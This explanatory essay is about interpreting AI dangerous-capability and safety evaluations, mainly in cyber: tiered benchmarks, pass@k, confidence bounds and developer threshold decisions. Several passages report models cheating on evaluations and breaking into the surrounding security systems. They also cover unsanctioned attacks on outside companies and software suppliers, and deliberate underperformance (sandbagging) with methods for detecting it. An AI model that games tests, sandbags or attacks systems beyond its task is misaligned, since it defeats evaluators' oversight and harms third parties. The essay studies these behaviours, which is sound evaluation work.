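If a model fails simple versions of a dangerous task, it very probably can't do the full version. AISI calls this an "inability" argument. In 2024 it published a template for using one in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A model that passes the simple versions may still fail the full version, because the full version may require skills that the simple ones don't test.

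The Rasch model illustrates how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose the easy tasks in the running example have a difficulty of −2 and the hard ones 2. A model that passes 5% of the easy tasks should then pass about 0.1% of the hard ones, so it almost certainly lacks the dangerous skill. A model that passes 95% of the easy tasks should pass 26% of the hard ones, and one that passes 99% should pass 64%. But on 60 easy tasks, these last two models should differ by only two or three failures, which could easily be luck, so only the hard tasks can distinguish them.

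Real tiers are less orderly. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark in which models attack real phones, databases and networks that contain no planted flaws. Irregular, a security company, sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
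| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Sol failed 86% of the time on the Easy tier, yet it solved Hard challenges at least as often as Easy ones. Failure on an easy task rules out a dangerous capability only if the capability depends on the skill the task tests, as it does in UK AISI's pair of DNA-retrieval tasks.

### The average, the hard tier and any-of-k success

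Evaluators can summarise the same results by the average over the suite, by the pass rate on the hardest tier, or by the share of hard tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. That share is pass@k, applied to one tier. Suppose models A and B get ten attempts at each of the ten hard tasks, and consider a new version of A that has gained a 5% chance on each of them:

| Model | Average | Hard-tier pass rate | Hard tasks solved at least once, on average |
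|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| New version of A | 72.5% | 5% | 4 of 10 |
| B, if it always solves the same four | 70.0% | 40% | 4 of 10 |
| B, if it has a 40% chance on each | 70.0% | 40% | 9.9 of 10 |

The average score hardly changes when A acquires the dangerous skill, and both versions of A score higher than B. The hard-tier pass rate shows B's advantage but doesn't distinguish a model that can solve four of the tasks from one that can solve nearly all of them. Any-of-ten success does distinguish them, but it gives the new version of A the same score as a model that solves four tasks every time.

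The right summary depends on how a failed attempt affects the attacker. Someone developing an attack on their own computer can keep trying until it works. At $168 per attempt, a 5% chance of success means an average cost of $3,360 per success, which many criminals could afford. In a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the chance of success on a single attempt matters more. AISI notes that its simulated networks don't penalise a model for actions that would set off security alerts.

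In their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported any-of-k success for tasks where a user could easily check whether an attempt had worked. On 40 challenges from public hacking contests, o1 succeeded on 35% of attempts and solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten tries. The best comparison model scored 30% and 35% on the same measures, so o1's lead was 5 points in per-attempt success and 10 points in challenges solved at least once.

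The choice of score can also change how alarming a result sounds. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios, and that it solved nine of the ten at least once.

Any-of-k success can only rise as $k$ grows, so a figure without its $k$ means little. A single run in which the model cheated can also change a hard task from "never solved" to "solved", though it would barely move an average over hundreds of attempts. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a person should read the record of a lone success before anyone bases a threshold decision on it.

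### How little zero successes prove

Suppose a model fails every task in the hard tier. If its true pass rate on tasks of this kind is $p$, the chance that it fails $n$ independent tasks is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails all ten randomly chosen tasks in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. A model that can do a quarter of the dangerous tasks would fail all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

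| Tasks, all failed | Highest compatible pass rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Hard tiers are usually small because hard tasks take a lot of work to build. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists only eight expert-level tasks among the 70 that the institute uses to compare models over time. A model that failed all eight could still have a true pass rate of up to 31%.

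Irregular's Elite tier can't be large either. Sol solved 34 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and no more than about 17% of any tier. If Irregular counted successes the same way for both figures, the three lower tiers must together contain at least 200 challenges, leaving at most about 26 for the Elite tier. Solving none of 26 challenges is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%.

Repeating the tasks helps less than it seems to. Ten failed attempts at each of ten tasks make 100 failures, and if all were independent, the limit would fall to 3%. But a model may be able to do some tasks every time and others never. In that case, the repeats add no information, and the model could still be able to do up to 26% of similar tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the attacks people worry about, which nobody can guarantee.

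A score of zero can also become outdated. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, success on a private set of hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Scores on the easy and medium tasks had been rising steadily throughout. Those gains were a warning that the hard-task score might not stay near zero, but they did not indicate how suddenly it would rise.

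### When failure is evidence

All these calculations treat a failure as a sign that the model can't do the task, but the model may have failed because it had poor tools, too little time, or a reason not to try.

The early version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the two institutes changed the prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors, and ran everything again. They still warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher, and some of the results fit that warning. On UK AISI's easiest cyber tier, o1 solved 79% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 90%. On the next tier they tied at 46%. Trouble with tools is a likely explanation when a model falls behind only on the simplest tasks, though chance is another.

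The software around a model can matter as much as the model. UK AISI found that in late 2024, the best agent software built by outsiders raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a basic setup. An attacker could use such software too, so a model that fails a dangerous task with the basic setup might still succeed in an attacker's hands.

Limits on time and tokens restrict the evidence in the same way, and failure is much stronger evidence of inability when extra time has stopped helping. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* mentions an expert-led test in which Astra needed 29 hours for its first success. An evaluation that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. By contrast, when Anthropic entered its model Claude in a 2025 contest between technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within the first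 hour but only two more over the next two days.

Refusals can also be mistaken for inability, but they are easier to spot. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mainly those on reverse engineering.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2025, UK AISI found that models can sometimes do this when a prompt tells them to, but it had no evidence of models doing it on their own. The institute has also tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging. If none of them works reliably on a given model, evaluators who conclude from its failures that it lacks a capability are partly trusting that it tried.

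### AISI's cyber tiers and their replacement

Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's cyber tasks illustrate why the conditions of a test belong next to its scores. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives approximate pass rates for all four tiers:

| Tier | Pass rate | Token limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 95% | 2.5 million |
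| Apprentice | 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | 73% | 50 million |

The practitioner tasks seem easier than the apprentice tasks, but the model had 20 times as many tokens for them.

Until April 2025, no model had completed any expert task, so 73% a year later is a very large change. A plain average would have made it look small, because only 8 of the 70 selected tasks are expert tasks, and a rise from 0% to 73% on those adds only about 8 points to the overall score. Having so few expert tasks also makes the 73% imprecise, since each one is worth 12.5 points.

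Models that score equally on every tier may not be equally dangerous. If a threshold concerns complete attacks, evaluators need to test whether models can carry them out. On these tasks, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels. But on AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI can't say whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

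The strongest models soon reached the ceiling. AISI predicted in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that environments without defences would stop distinguishing the most capable models, and it set out to build harder ones. One is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened security and no planted route for an attacker. It took five months to build, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

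Two models had solved Zero Energy by December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The formula for zero successes also applies when every run succeeds, so 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and 11 out of 11 with 76%. These rates apply only to this network, and Zero Energy counts as a single task when judging how many other networks the models could break into.

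The network was also easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature, and no security team was watching. Still, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The result may overstate how well the models would do against a defended company and also understate what they could do with a larger budget or a human partner.

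Both Astra models score 100%, so the pass rate no longer separates them, but time and cost do. Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit AISI sets when it compares models on its shorter tasks, and would have counted as a failure under that limit.

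### How OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, and the top two are High and Critical. The definition of Critical for cyber in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains no score. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

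High average scores alone haven't determined these judgements. OpenAI's models scored 27% on a set of security challenges in August 2025 and 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. At that point, OpenAI still described High as a level that upcoming models might reach. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. OpenAI later placed GPT-5.6 below Critical because the models could find flaws and build parts of attacks, but couldn't complete an attack on a hardened target without help.

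In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September, after more evidence came in, it concluded that Astra had. The first statement puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe. Because a few failures on hard tasks are weak evidence of safety, a developer that applies this standard strictly will often have to treat a model as dangerous before anyone has seen it perform the dangerous task.

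Astra's most impressive score, 100% on ExploitBench, was among the weaker evidence on whether it met the first Critical condition. That condition concerns unknown flaws, while ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might also have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra then found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built complete attacks on both.

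Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because the targets were different and one verified success outweighs many failures when the question is whether a model can do something at all. But the first condition requires success against "many" systems, and the public evidence is largely about one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge that the skill would carry over to others, which was the cautious choice, but outsiders can't derive that judgment from the published results.

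Outsiders can check a numerical tripwire like the LiveCodeBench rule much more easily, but it only decides when closer testing begins.

### Suites that measure unsafe behaviour

Other suites test whether a model behaves badly, for example by cheating or by helping to hide a mistake. Their harder cases put stronger pressure on the model to misbehave or involve harm that is more difficult to notice. This reverses the logic of ruling in and ruling out. A model that misbehaves under mild pressure will probably misbehave under strong pressure too, but good behaviour under mild pressure doesn't show how the model will behave under strong pressure.

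An average violation rate can conceal this just as an average score can. Suppose a suite has 90 cases with mild pressure and 10 with severe pressure. One model misbehaves in 1% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones, for an average of 5.9%. A second model misbehaves in 6% of both. The first model has the slightly better average, although it misbehaves far more often under severe pressure. Adding another 100 mild cases would lower the first model's average to about 3.5% without any change in its behaviour.

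After an incident in which agents taking a cyber evaluation attacked another company's systems, OpenAI tested models on only the hardest tasks from that evaluation, some of them impossible. The models could break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work, and the difficulty of the tasks put pressure on them to cheat. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The two models would probably have looked more alike on easy tasks, since a model that can solve a task has less reason to cheat.

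The zero-success formula also applies to violations. If 100 independent tests produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and that limit holds only for situations like the ones tested. Four weeks later, AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so its perfect record in one kind of test evidently didn't carry over to another.

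*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour. Its benchmark has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight aspects of teamwork. In each task, a scripted teammate causes a problem, for instance by pressing the model to take an unsafe shortcut. The model first attempts the task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it can solve alone count toward its score, which separates bad behaviour from lack of skill. Models are therefore scored on different sets of tasks (238 for GPT-6 Astra but 129 for gpt-oss-120b), though Wu and colleagues found that estimating the missing results changed the scores little.

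Three of the eight aspects concern safety or honesty most directly:

| Model | All eight aspects | Resisting unsafe pressure | Reporting misconduct | Taking over from a model that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5% | 97% | 100% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0% | 93% | 100% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.6% | 94% | 100% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.4% | 69% | 82% | 57% |
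| gpt-oss-120b | 19.1% | 59% | 38% | 7% |

Argon and Astra have almost the same overall score but differ by 14 points on taking over. Grok is far behind Opus 5.5 overall but well ahead of it on taking over. Even the perfect scores for reporting misconduct come from at most 30 tasks each, so they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% on similar tasks.

The last column comes closest to a grade for subtle harm. The problem is obvious when a teammate proposes an unsafe shortcut or asks the model to hide a result. But when the model inherits work from another model that cheated on its tests or wrote a false record, it has to find the problem itself, then repair the work and tell the team. Most models in the table do worse at this than at resisting open pressure. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of subtlety alone.

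The benchmark doesn't grade the tasks within each aspect by severity or by strength of pressure. The scripted teammate repeatedly presses the model over three to eight rounds, but a model that gives in at the first request gets the same pass-or-fail score as one that gives in at the last. Recording the round in which each model gives in would show how much pressure it can withstand, without requiring any new tasks.
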